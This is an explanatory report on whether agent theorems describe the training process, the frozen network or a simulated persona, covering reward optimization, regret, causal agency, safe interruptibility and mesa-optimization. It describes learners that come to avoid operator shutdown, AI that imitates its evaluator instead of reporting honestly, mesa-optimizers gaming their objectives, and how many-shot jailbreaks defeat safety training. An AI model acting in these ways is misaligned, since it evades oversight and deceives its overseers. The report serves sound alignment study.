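# What theorems about agents describe: the learning process, the trained policy or the simulated character

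## Three objects that a theorem about agents can describe

In the theory of artificial intelligence, a theorem about agents is a mathematical result that assumes something about how an agent makes choices and derives what it must then do, learn or prefer. Such results come from decision theory, economics and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines a group of recent theorems that try to formalize the idea that artificial agents will tend to seek power, and considers what they imply about the risk from real agents. Theorems about agents usually assume a single agent, but it is not obvious what that agent would be in a present-day chatbot. The candidates are the training process, the network it produced, and the character, normally a helpful assistant, in whose voice the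 network writes.

Confusing these objects leads to bad inferences. Convergence theorems in reinforcement learning prove that, under stated conditions, a learning algorithm ends with behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. It does not follow that a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning wants reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, attacked this inference with the example of value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated values, one for each state of the world. The algorithm repeatedly passes value back from each state to its neighbours, so a large reward far away raises the estimates of all the states that lead to it. Once the estimates settle, the agent acts to reach the states with the highest ones. If taking drugs on the other side of the world carried a huge reward, enough passes would yield a policy of travelling there. The proof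 guarantees this for an algorithm that updates the whole table, but a neural network learns only from the situations it encounters. Turner remarks that any real system that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself.

The word "wants" also needs defining. Turner reserves "reward optimizer" for a system that reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. Suppose that in training the reward arrives exactly when the system reaches a goal, and that the goal is the only red object in sight. Training then equally favours getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things, so a high score is not evidence of which one the system wants. This does not show that the chatbot is indifferent to reward. A note that Turner added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more probable without learning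 a model of the world. A reply in *When is reward ever the optimization target* objects that even these methods may produce a network whose own inner procedure optimises reward. The convergence theorem does not settle whether they do. Part of the difficulty is vocabulary. In the comments on *Reward is the optimization target of capabilities*, one participant admitted to having been imprecise and planned to argue against using "agents" for "policy networks".

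### Policies, rewards and regret

The agent acts on an environment, which is everything outside it that its actions can affect. Its policy is the rule by which it acts, usually by assigning probabilities to actions given what it has observed. The agent receives a numerical reward as it acts, and the standard aim is to maximize the expected total. A learning algorithm sets the policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the policy adjustable parameters, which a separate algorithm updates from the record of observations, actions and rewards, on a slower time scale than the acting. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020), a policy maps states to probabilities of actions, and a reinforcement learning algorithm maps histories to policies.

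Theorems about learners often bound their regret, which is how much less reward a learner gets than the best available policy would. Cumulative regret is the total shortfall over the whole period of learning, while simple regret is the shortfall of the final choice alone. O'Donoghue and colleagues give a simple example. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2 in one possible world and −2 in another, and the agent does not know which world it is in. Every other action gives slightly less than 1. A good learner tries action 2 first. If the reward is 2, it keeps taking action 2 and has no regret. If the reward is −2, its regret is 3, because action 1 would have given 1, and it takes action 1 from then on. Its cumulative regret therefore never exceeds 3, and no algorithm has a better worst case when there are more than three rounds. Its simple regret after the first round is zero.

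By comparison, a rule that ignores the past does worse. Over 100 rounds, always taking action 1 gives a regret of 100 in the favourable world, and always taking action 2 gives a regret of 300 in the unfavourable one. The best compromise, taking action 2 at random a quarter of the time, still gives a regret of 75 in either world. But if we consider only the favourable world, always taking action 2 gives no regret, even though the rule learns nothing. O'Donoghue and colleagues make the general point that for any single known environment, a non-learning algorithm that returns the right policy scores perfectly. A claim about learning must therefore cover a family of environments.

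Guarantees of low regret across a family of environments need some assumption that mistakes are recoverable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) repeats an example with two environments. In one, action α leads to "hell", where the reward is always 0, and action β leads to "heaven", where the reward is always 1. In the other, the two actions swap places. The learner can never leave heaven or hell, so whatever it does first, its regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the environments.

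Mathematically, the modeller has some freedom in deciding what to call the learner and what to call the policy. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines a learning algorithm as a map from histories of observations to probabilities of actions, which also describes a policy with a memory. The good learner above is one such map, since it takes action 2, looks at the result and proceeds accordingly. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) distinguishes two policies within a single design, the one that the agent executes while it learns and the target policy that it is learning. With language models, engineers draw the line between learner and policy more firmly, at the moment when training stops.

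### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word). Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first phase of training, called pre-training, developers adjust the weights so that the network better predicts how books, articles, computer code and forum discussions continue. This reduces a measure of error called the loss. The resulting network is called a base model.

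To predict text well, a model has to model people, including invented ones, as well as grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a base model continuing a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a reference, unaware that he has been trying to get the same job. A plausible next sentence depends on what each of them believes and wants. If the text is laid out as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", the base model predicts what the Assistant writes next, so it can already serve as a rough chatbot.

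Post-training then adjusts the weights further. Developers train the network on dialogues, partly by example and partly by reinforcement learning, to make helpful and accurate replies more probable and harmful ones less probable. Heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, reports that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training.

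After that the developers release the model, and its weights normally stop changing. *SoftModel* (2026) describes this practice as almost universal. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) explains that the reasons are partly institutional: benchmark results, security reviews, integration tests and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of weights, and a model that kept changing would lose its certification. Both papers propose ways for a model to keep learning after release, so the practice could change. Even with fixed weights, the network's output depends on the new text it receives at every step.

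### The three objects in symbols

Let $D$ stand for everything a system learns from: text, example dialogues, rewards. The learning algorithm $L$ turns data into weights:

$$w = L(D).$$

The learning process is $L$ together with its data, its reward or loss, and the environment that supplies them.

The trained policy is the network with $w$ held fixed. Write $h$ for the history, meaning all the text or observations so far, and $a$ for the next word or action. The policy is then

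$$\pi_w(a \mid h),$$

the probability of $a$ given $h$. A chatbot's policy in this sense includes its conduct in every conversation it might ever have, along with whatever it would write if someone gave it half a recipe or a page of code.

For the characters, write $z$ for a possible speaker or agent in the text. The policy becomes a weighted sum over characters:

$$\pi_w(a \mid h) = \sum_z p_w(z \mid h)\, \pi_w(a \mid h, z).$$

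Here $p_w(z \mid h)$ is the probability, given the text so far, that character $z$ is speaking, and $\pi_w(a \mid h, z)$ is what that character would do. *PICLe* (2024), a paper on eliciting particular personas from language models, uses the same decomposition with an integral instead of a sum. The formal statement in *The persona selection model* also has this structure. Pre-training teaches the model a distribution over personas, post-training shifts it towards personas that would have given the rewarded answers, and the conversation shifts it again.

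An example with invented figures illustrates the equation. Suppose a user asks for something harmful, and the system simulates a cautious assistant with probability 0.9 and a careless one with probability 0.1. The cautious assistant would comply 1% of the time and the careless one 80%, so the system complies with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 9%. Now suppose the user precedes the request with many sample dialogues in which the assistant obeys everything, and this shifts the probabilities of the two characters to 0.2 and 0.8. Compliance rises to 64%, although the network's weights and each character's compliance rate are unchanged. Marks and colleagues similarly explain the many-shot jailbreak, a real technique for defeating safety training.

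The equation by itself proves very little, because the rules of probability make it true for any set of labels $z$. *R$^2$A* (2026), which splits a model's output into selecting a persona and then realising it, similarly cautions that the split is functional and need not correspond to separate modules in the network. Describing a model in terms of characters adds content only with the further claim that a few recognisable characters carry most of the probability and keep their traits across contexts. Marks and colleagues do not claim that a single coherent Assistant persists across contexts, or that the Assistant explains everything the system does.

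### Finding the object of a theorem

The object of a theorem is whatever must satisfy its assumptions for the conclusion to follow. Papers rarely name it, and the term "the agent" doesn't show which object is meant. Readers can usually identify it by asking what "for all" ranges over, what the proof holds fixed, and what has to change when the world changes.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns the last of these into a definition: a system is an agent if changing the effects of its actions would lead it to adopt a different policy. The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If the probability that the cheese is on the right falls to 0.1, the two figures swap, and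 a mouse that knows about the change will go left. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A thermostat is not an agent either, because it would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together do meet the definition. In reinforcement learning, the training process counts as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, while the frozen policy in general does not.

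They also distinguish changes to the world that happen before a policy is chosen from those that happen after. An agent can adapt only to the first kind. Working out which object a theorem describes is largely a matter of seeing which kind of change the theorem is about.

Here is an invented theorem to practise on, with $X$ for the agent.

> Suppose that $X$'s behaviour earns the highest expected reward available in every environment of some family.
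> If no single behaviour is best in both of two environments $M$ and $M'$ in that family, then $X$ behaves differently in $M$ and $M'$.

The one-line proof is that if $X$ behaved the same way in both cases, that behaviour would be best in both. The theorem's meaning depends on what $X$ refers to.

When $X$ is the learning process, "every environment" means every training environment. The algorithm $L$ stays fixed and the weights adapt. If one training run has the cheese mostly on the right, another has it mostly on the left, and both succeed completely, they produce policies that behave differently. This implies nothing about how a single trained network behaves when it is moved from $M$ to $M'$.

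Let $X$ be the trained policy $\pi_w$. Its weights are fixed, so only the history $h$ can vary. If the two mazes look the same from the starting square and the network gets only one move, it must give the same probabilities in both. It therefore cannot be best in both, so the supposition is false and the theorem, though valid, does not apply. If an arrow on the wall pointed to the likelier square, or if the network's input included the results of earlier attempts, the supposition could be true. Whether it is true would depend on what the network learned in training, and someone would have to test it.

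Let $X$ be a character, say a clever mouse in a story that the model is writing. The environments are versions of the story, and "reward" means the cheese the mouse is after, not the signal that trained the network. The theorem's assumption is that the model writes the mouse as making the best choice in each version. A model that is bad at mazes will write a mouse that is bad at mazes. The conclusion constrains only $\pi_w(a \mid h, z)$. It therefore constrains the output text only to the extent that the model is currently writing as the mouse and not in some other voice.

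### Transfer and bridging assumptions

A conclusion transfers when it holds, exactly or approximately, for a real trained system. Applying a conclusion proved for one object to another requires a bridging assumption, a premise that the proof does not contain. For example, suppose that, given the history, character $z$ has probability at least $1-\delta$. Then the system's probability of any next action is within $\delta$ of the character's own, because the other characters have a combined probability of at most $\delta$. The bridging assumption here is that $\delta$ is small, which needs support from evidence about the model.

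To conclude from the convergence theorem that a chatbot wants reward, we need three assumptions that the proof doesn't establish, though any of them might be true of a given system. The first is that training came close enough to the theorem's conditions. The second is that conversations after release resemble the ones in training, or that the network behaves as well in the new ones as in the old. The third, needed to justify the word "wants", is that the network scored well because it pursued reward, and not because it pursued something that accompanied reward, like the red object.

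There are three views about which object the theorems apply to. One is that they apply to the learning process, which adapts as the proofs require. Another is that they apply to the trained policy, which is what people deploy and which may be a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself searches for actions that score well on some internal objective. The third is that they apply to the simulated character, with the network treated as the simulator that generates it. The disagreement is about whether a learner's guarantee still holds once the weights are frozen, whether a frozen network can itself learn or optimise, and whether the character explains the system's goal-directed behaviour.

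## The case for the learning process

In proofs about agents, the agent can usually find out what the world is like and adapt its behaviour to fit. A network's weights adapt in this way only during training and are fixed afterwards. So if the theorems' conclusions depend on something that adapts, they most naturally describe the training process, perhaps together with the people who run it.

*Discovering Agents* defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects. By this test the training process is an agent and the frozen policy in general is not, though a frozen network that adapts to what it reads might be. Kenton and colleagues concede that having to look at how a system was made may seem inconvenient, but they think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

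### Mechanism variables

An ordinary causal model of the mouse on the ice has three variables: its decision $D$ to go left or right, its resulting position $X$, and its utility $U$, which is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The decision influences the position, and the position influences the utility. Kenton and colleagues give each variable a mechanism variable, written with a tilde, which determines how that variable depends on its causes. Here $\tilde X$ is the probability $p$ that the mouse ends up where it meant to go, $\tilde U$ is the probability $q$ that the cheese is on the right, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule. An arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$ means that the mouse's rule changes when the cheese tends to be somewhere else, which an experimenter can test.

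The two layers correspond to two times at which someone can intervene. Suppose the mouse plays the game repeatedly and learns only from earlier rounds. In a pre-policy intervention, an experimenter changes a mechanism in every round, so the mouse can learn about the change and choose a new rule. In a post-policy intervention, the experimenter waits until learning has settled and then interferes in a single round, for example by moving the mouse, so the mouse's rule cannot take account of the change. For a network with frozen weights, any intervention after training ends is post-policy. Changing the simulator before then can affect the weights, but changing the world after release cannot, however long the change lasts.

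Mechanism variables also help show what an agent wants. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it found the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting its rule to the ice, so it must have cared about its position only as a means. The mouse responds to the cheese's location for its own sake, since nothing else in the model depends on the cheese, and it would stop responding if its choice no longer had any effect. Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into an algorithm that labels some variables as decisions and others as utilities. They prove that the labels are correct under certain assumptions, including that every agent plays a best response after every change of mechanism. Real training runs often stop short of the best policy, so the proof describes an idealised learner.

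### The mouse, retrained and frozen

In the original maze, $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.9$. The mouse's 70% chance of success when it tries to go right is the sum of two cases, going right when the cheese is there and slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.$$

The advantage of right over left is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, so right is better when $p$ and $q$ are both above one half or both below it.

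If the experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1, a mouse retrained in the new world goes left and stays at 70%, while a mouse with a frozen rule keeps going right and falls to 30%. The table shows two more changes, calculated with the same formula.

| Chance of going where intended ($p$) | Chance cheese is on the right ($q$) | Frozen mouse, always right | Retrained mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 70%, goes right |
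| 0.75 | 0.6 | 55% | 55%, goes right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70%, goes left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 70%, goes right |

In the second row, the change to the world is too small to alter the best choice, so an experimenter who tried only this change could not tell the two mice apart. In the last row, the ice has become so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, but the cheese has moved too. These changes cancel out, so the frozen mouse scores 70% by luck, like the rock that blocks the pipe. A high score in a new environment is therefore weak evidence that a system adapts. To get better evidence, an experimenter has to look at how the system's behaviour varies across changes that call for different behaviour.

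### What a diagram of the finished system leaves out

Leaving training out of a model can lead to wrong conclusions about safety. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a content recommendation system rewarded for clicks might learn to push people towards extreme opinions, because extreme opinions make clicks easier to predict. An earlier paper proposed rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. In a causal diagram of this design, the user's changed opinions do not affect the reward, so the system seems to have no incentive to change them.

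Kenton and colleagues point out that the answer depends on where the user model came from. Engineers commonly fit it to past clicks. In that case, if people had reacted differently to recommendations, the click data would have been different, and so would the user model and the policy trained against it. The policy has therefore adapted to how recommendations influence people, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence. Someone who examined only the finished recommender and took its user model as given would miss this.

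Another of their examples complicates the idea that the learning process is a single chooser. In an actor-critic system, the critic learns to predict reward and the actor selects actions based on those predictions. When the model is fine-grained, the algorithm finds two agents with different utilities. The critic's utility depends on how accurate its predictions are, and the actor's depends on the predictions themselves. When the model is coarser, with fewer variables, the algorithm finds one agent whose utility is the reward. Both descriptions are accurate. But a plausible diagram that treats only the critic as an agent wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence the world or its reward. A theorem that assumes one chooser with one utility function therefore applies to such a process only in the coarser model.

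### Theorems about policy oracles

Some theorems describe a policy oracle, which maps each possible change in the environment to the policy the agent would adopt under that change. A learning process is one example, because it trains a policy for whatever world it is given. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an oracle that does well under enough changes must encode a causal model of its environment, meaning which variables influence which and with what probabilities.

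The theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision to maximise a given utility. It assumes that the decision does not affect the parts of the environment that the utility depends on, and that no single policy is best for every probability distribution over the environment. The changes to the environment are local interventions, which set or transform a variable without reference to the others, and random mixtures of these. Someone who knows the optimal policy for every such mixture can work out the causal graph and the joint probabilities of everything that influences the utility. This holds for all environments except a set of finely tuned cases with measure zero. If the policies fall short of the optimum by at most $\delta$, the recovered probabilities have errors that grow linearly with $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, and weak causal links may go undetected. Conversely, anyone who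 has an accurate causal model can work out good policies for the changed environments.

The proof works by querying the oracle with different mixtures and looking for the points at which the best decision flips. Suppose a spectator bets on where the cheese is, knowing that it starts on the right with probability 0.9 and how the experimenter interferes. The example uses a spectator because the mouse's decision affects its own position, which violates the assumptions. With probability $r$ the experimenter moves the cheese to the left, and otherwise leaves it where it was. The cheese is then on the right with probability $0.9(1-r)$, and the best bet switches from right to left when this equals one half, at $r = 4/9$. Someone who sees only the bets can recover the original probability from this switching point, since $0.5 / (5/9) = 0.9$. If the spectator's bets are good but not optimal, with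 a regret of up to 0.05, the switch may come a little early or late, and the recovered probability lies between about 0.86 and 0.95.

The direction of causation can show up in a similar way. Suppose a lamp that the spectator cannot see is on more often when the cheese is on the right than when it is on the left. If the cheese's position controls the lamp, forcing the lamp on doesn't change where the cheese is, so the best bet still switches at $r = 4/9$. If the lamp attracts the person who puts out the cheese, forcing it on makes the cheese even more likely to be on the right, and the best bet switches at a higher value of $r$.

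It matters a great deal whether the trained spectator or the learning process contains this causal model. Suppose we retrain the spectator from scratch after every change. Each trained spectator always makes the same bet, "right" or "left", and nothing in it encodes the number 0.9. We can recover the number only from the pattern of bets across many retrainings, and the learning process could produce this pattern by observing each new world afresh. Since a learning process includes its environment, we learn little by finding that the process as a whole contains a model of the environment.

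Richens and Everitt focus on a more interesting case, agents that know what has changed but must adapt without retraining or practice. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received some treatment, and who cannot learn its effects by making random decisions and seeing what happens. Here the description of the change is an input to a single policy, and a frozen network could be that policy. The theorem would then imply that the network's policy encodes a causal model, so it supports the learning-process view less than the word "learn" in the paper's title suggests. The theorem does not establish whether a particular frozen network performs well under all the changes that the proof requires. Richens and Everitt list the size of this set as a limitation, though they expect that robustness to fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge.

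Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, separate the learning process from the agent it produces more explicitly. They define an agent as a policy oracle, and a training strategy as the objective, data collection and algorithm that produce an agent. They call an agent robustly capable if its policy is optimal under every change. They ask whether any training strategy can guarantee an AI that honestly reports its beliefs, even about things its developers cannot observe.

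Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI trained to predict whether pieces of computer code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. If every label in the training data is right, an AI that predicts whether the code is correct gets the same score as one that predicts what the engineer would say. The two give different answers about code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator (here, the engineer) makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions, then the strategy may produce the AI that imitates the evaluator. They derive this from a more general lemma that if the training environments do not distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, an indifferent strategy may produce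 an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. They also prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent imitates the evaluator.

The word "may" here refers to the range of agents that the strategy could have produced. A developer with one frozen network can infer that its good training record does not prove it honest, but cannot infer that it is dishonest, or even how likely that is. A real learning algorithm might also favour one kind of agent over the other, which would break the indifference assumption. The impossibility theorem is therefore most naturally read as a claim about the learning process. But the agent in it is still the product of training, and it has to adapt. In another of the paper's examples, an AI that answers questions about the weather learns after deployment that a wind gauge has jammed and stops trusting the gauge.

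### Safe interruptibility

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) contains a clearer example of a theorem about learners. The paper is about whether a learning system that an operator sometimes has to override will learn to avoid being overridden. In its example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. If the robot learns from this that going outside earns little reward, it will stay inside even on dry days. Roughly, a learner is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it converges to the behaviour that would have been best without them.

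Q-learning has this property under suitable conditions, and Sarsa does not. Both algorithms keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and both update it after each step. Write $r$ for the reward just received, $s'$ for the next state and $\gamma$ for the weight given to future reward. The algorithms move the estimate towards different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}}).$$

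Suppose the robot gets a reward of 0.8 for sorting boxes inside. If it goes to the door, it can fetch a box from outside for a reward of 1 or turn back for 0, but half the time an operator makes it turn back. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), Q-learning values the door at 1, the value of the best action available there, so the robot goes to the door. Sarsa values the door at 0.5, the average over the actions the robot actually took, including the ones the operator forced on it, so the robot learns to stay inside. Orseau and Armstrong show how to repair Sarsa by updating on the action the robot would have chosen for itself. Unmodified policy gradient methods have the same problem as Sarsa because they reinforce actions according to the rewards that actually followed.

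Suppose that a Q-learning run and a Sarsa run ended with identical tables of values. Once frozen, the two robots would behave identically, yet the theorem applies to only one of the algorithms. It must therefore describe how a system learns from interruptions, not how the trained system behaves. It also describes the long run, in which the learner has tried every action in every state again and again. Developers who freeze a network earlier cannot infer from the theorem that the network will let them switch it off. Nor can they infer that it will resist just because they used a policy gradient method.

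### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy makes learning central to the theory of agents. In *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda* (2018), she treats alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, as part of a general mathematical theory of intelligence. She prefers to specify the properties an agent should have before looking for algorithms that have them. She states these properties in the language of learning theory, with the eventual aim of developing a quantitative theory of risk.

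The basic property is learnability. Take a class of possible environments, and let $\gamma$ measure how patient the agent is, with values close to 1 meaning that it cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present. Let $V^*_e(\gamma)$ be the best achievable value in environment $e$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The class is learnable if there is a choice of policy $\pi_\gamma$ for each level of patience such that, in every environment $e$ of the class,

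$$V^*_e(\gamma) - V^{\pi_\gamma}_e(\gamma) \to 0 \quad \text{as } \gamma \to 1.$$

The policy does not depend on the environment $e$, so the agent starts without knowing which environment it is in. A patient enough agent must lose almost nothing by having to find out.

The heaven and hell environments do not form a learnable class, because the agent's first action may be an irreversible mistake. Kosoy calls such mistakes traps and regards them as a central difficulty. In delegative reinforcement learning, one of her proposals, the agent can hand a decision to a human advisor. If the advisor reliably avoids traps and sometimes takes good actions, the agent can learn from the advisor which actions are safe, and a regret bound can be proved.

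This agenda is probably the purest version of the view that agents are learners, but it does not require the learning to happen in a network's weights. In the formalism, $\pi_\gamma$ is a map from histories to actions. A frozen network is also such a map, though someone would have to show that it achieves low regret across the class. A bound proved for the training algorithm may not hold for the frozen network.

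### Developers as part of the process

One objection is that real training algorithms don't find optimal policies, because they get stuck and learn only from the situations they happen to encounter. A defender of the learning-process view can reply by counting the researchers as part of the learning process. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* locates the optimisation in the people who work on AI capabilities. If a method gets a low reward, they change the architecture, the training data or the amount of exploration, and if that fails they try another method. The systems that survive are the ones that score well. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues' thermostat counts as an agent only together with its designers.

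The reply makes it more plausible that something in the system searches for high reward, but it also changes the goal of that search. Developers consider cost, speed and what customers like as well as reward, and if a system scores well by doing something they dislike, they rewrite the reward function. We can apply the test that showed the mouse cares about its position only as a means. If reward no longer led to useful behaviour, developers would stop selecting for it. Reward is therefore only a means in the larger process, and a theorem about an agent whose utility is reward has the wrong utility function for that process. The larger process is also less unified, since it includes many people who may disagree about what they want.

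### Is the choice of level arbitrary?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent in one drawing but not the other, although the mouse is the same in both. If they are right, the claim that the training process is an agent and the frozen policy isn't might reflect the modeller's choices more than any fact about AI.

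Kenton and colleagues' account of repeated play is at least part of an answer. In an appendix, they start with a learner that repeatedly chooses between options and receives a reward. A model of two successive rounds that includes the mechanisms can show how the second round's decision rule depends on the learner's choice and reward in the first. If the modeller removes that choice and reward and then merges the corresponding mechanisms of the two rounds, an arrow remains from the mechanism for reward to the decision rule. The arrow therefore stands for an ordinary sequence of events, in which earlier rewards come out differently and the learner's later rule changes as a result. The modeller still decides whether to include the mechanisms, but once they are in the model, whether the later rule depends on the earlier rewards is an empirical question.

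MacDermott and colleagues offer an alternative that needs no mechanism variables. They measure how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it optimises a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random. Actions that are uniquely best get the maximum score, and random actions get zero. In their example, a mouse can see which side the cheese is on. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and a mouse that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19. The measure gives degrees of goal-directedness and applies directly to a frozen policy.

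The mouse on the ice shows a weakness in this measure. Always going right scores 0.69 when the cheese is usually on the right, where it is the uniquely best policy, and also when the cheese is usually on the left, where it is the uniquely worst. The scores match because the measure counts reliably avoiding a goal as just as goal-directed as pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give policies that avoid the goal a negative score instead, but then the same frozen mouse would go from one extreme to the other when the cheese moved. They acknowledge that their measure holds only for the distribution on which it is computed, and suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour. So the measure avoids one arbitrary choice but can't distinguish a mouse that tracks the cheese from one that reaches it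 by luck.

David Abel and colleagues raise a broader challenge in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference. An agent is supposed to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have goals and adapt, and they argue that each of these properties depends on a prior choice by the observer. For example, when a system's behaviour changes, an observer can describe it as switching from one policy to another or as following a single policy with a memory. This suggests that no level is privileged, and that the training process, the network and perhaps even the character could each count as an agent in some frame.

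Kenton and colleagues accept a version of this. They imagine a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which someone then builds. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, their algorithm labels the blueprint as a decision aimed at accuracy. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the algorithm labels the thermometer as the decision. If the modeller leaves out accuracy instead, the blueprint is a decision aimed at producing a certain kind of thermometer. They regard all three as reasonable descriptions of the same facts.

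Because agency depends on the frame, we can't claim that the learning process is the only real agent. Some readings of a theorem are still better than others, because once we choose a frame, we can't choose all of its consequences. Suppose we put the weights inside the boundary, hold them fixed and give the mouse no sign of where the cheese is. The mouse then goes right in every world, and no further choice of description makes it adapt. A theorem's assumptions also narrow the options by specifying what varies and what has to respond. Safe interruptibility requires the update rule to respond, while Richens and Everitt's theorem requires a response from either a training process or a policy that receives a description of the change.

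The right object to study also depends on the purpose of the inquiry. If developers are deciding how to train their next system, it is the learning process, since they can still change what the system learns from. But if they want to know what a released model will do when the world changes, it is the network itself, because the training run is over and nothing else could respond to the change.

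## The case for the trained policy

Once developers release a model, its users deal only with the network. A proof about the learning algorithm helps predict the system's behaviour only as far as it narrows down which network the algorithm produced. If many networks are consistent with the proof, predicting what the released system will do requires a theory of the network itself.

### Two optimizers and two objectives

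Much of the vocabulary for this view comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The definition concerns mechanism, not behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to improve its score, is an optimizer, but the network it produces may or may not be one.

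If the network is an optimizer too, the training algorithm is the base optimizer and the network is the mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". The base objective is the loss or reward by which training compares networks. The mesa-objective is whatever the network uses to compare its own possible actions. Programmers write the first but not the second. In this report's notation, and on the simplifying assumption that the network optimises its own objective perfectly, the relation is

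$$w^* = \arg\max_w \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_w)\big], \qquad \pi_w = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid w)\big].$$

The left-hand formula contains the policy but not $O_{\text{mesa}}$. Two networks with different mesa-objectives get the same score if they act alike in training, so a proof that training finds the best weights does not determine which mesa-objective the network has. After training, the network's actions no longer depend on the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues therefore warn that safety properties of the base optimizer may not carry over to the mesa-optimizer.

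They illustrate the gap with three cleaning robots. One values sweeping dusty floors, so when it can, it scatters the dust again to keep sweeping. Another values having dust in its vacuum cleaner and eventually vacuums up the soil from a potted plant. The third wants as little stuff as possible to exist, and cleans well because it wrongly believes that picking up dirt destroys it. All three could earn excellent scores in training. The third is the most awkward for developers, because it would stop cleaning when it learned more about the world.

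Why would training produce a network that searches, when it could produce a large collection of good habits? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose an environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a budget of $P$ bits of "optimization power", where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. It can spend the budget on tuning the network's response to each situation, or it can spend $f(x)$ of it on building a search procedure that supplies $x$ bits afresh in every situation. The total per situation is

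$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

For example, let $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = x^2$. With ten kinds of situation, the best choice is $x = 5$, and search supplies only 5 of the 102.5 bits. With a hundred kinds, it is best to use all of $P$ for search, which supplies about 32 bits per situation, compared with 10 from tuning alone. In this model, varied tasks therefore favour search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable assumptions, and it does not cover whether gradient descent can reach such a network by small improvements. In 2019 they thought that systems at the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. Later experiments on learned planning give evidence about whether networks have since come closer to doing so.

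### Reward as an update

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* goes further and denies that reward is best thought of as an objective, even for the training process. It credits an earlier essay, *Utility ≠ Reward*, with observing that training uses reward to optimise an agent but does not necessarily make the agent optimise for reward. Turner adds that reward and utility are different kinds of thing, since a utility function ranks outcomes and reward changes a network.

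The simplest policy gradient method shows what he means. After the network takes action $a$ given history $h$ and receives reward $R$, the algorithm changes the weights as follows:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\, R\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid h).$$

The gradient term is the direction in which a small change in the weights makes $a$ more probable, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Reward multiplies the step, but it need not be an input the network uses to choose its next action. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid suggesting that the agent enjoys it.

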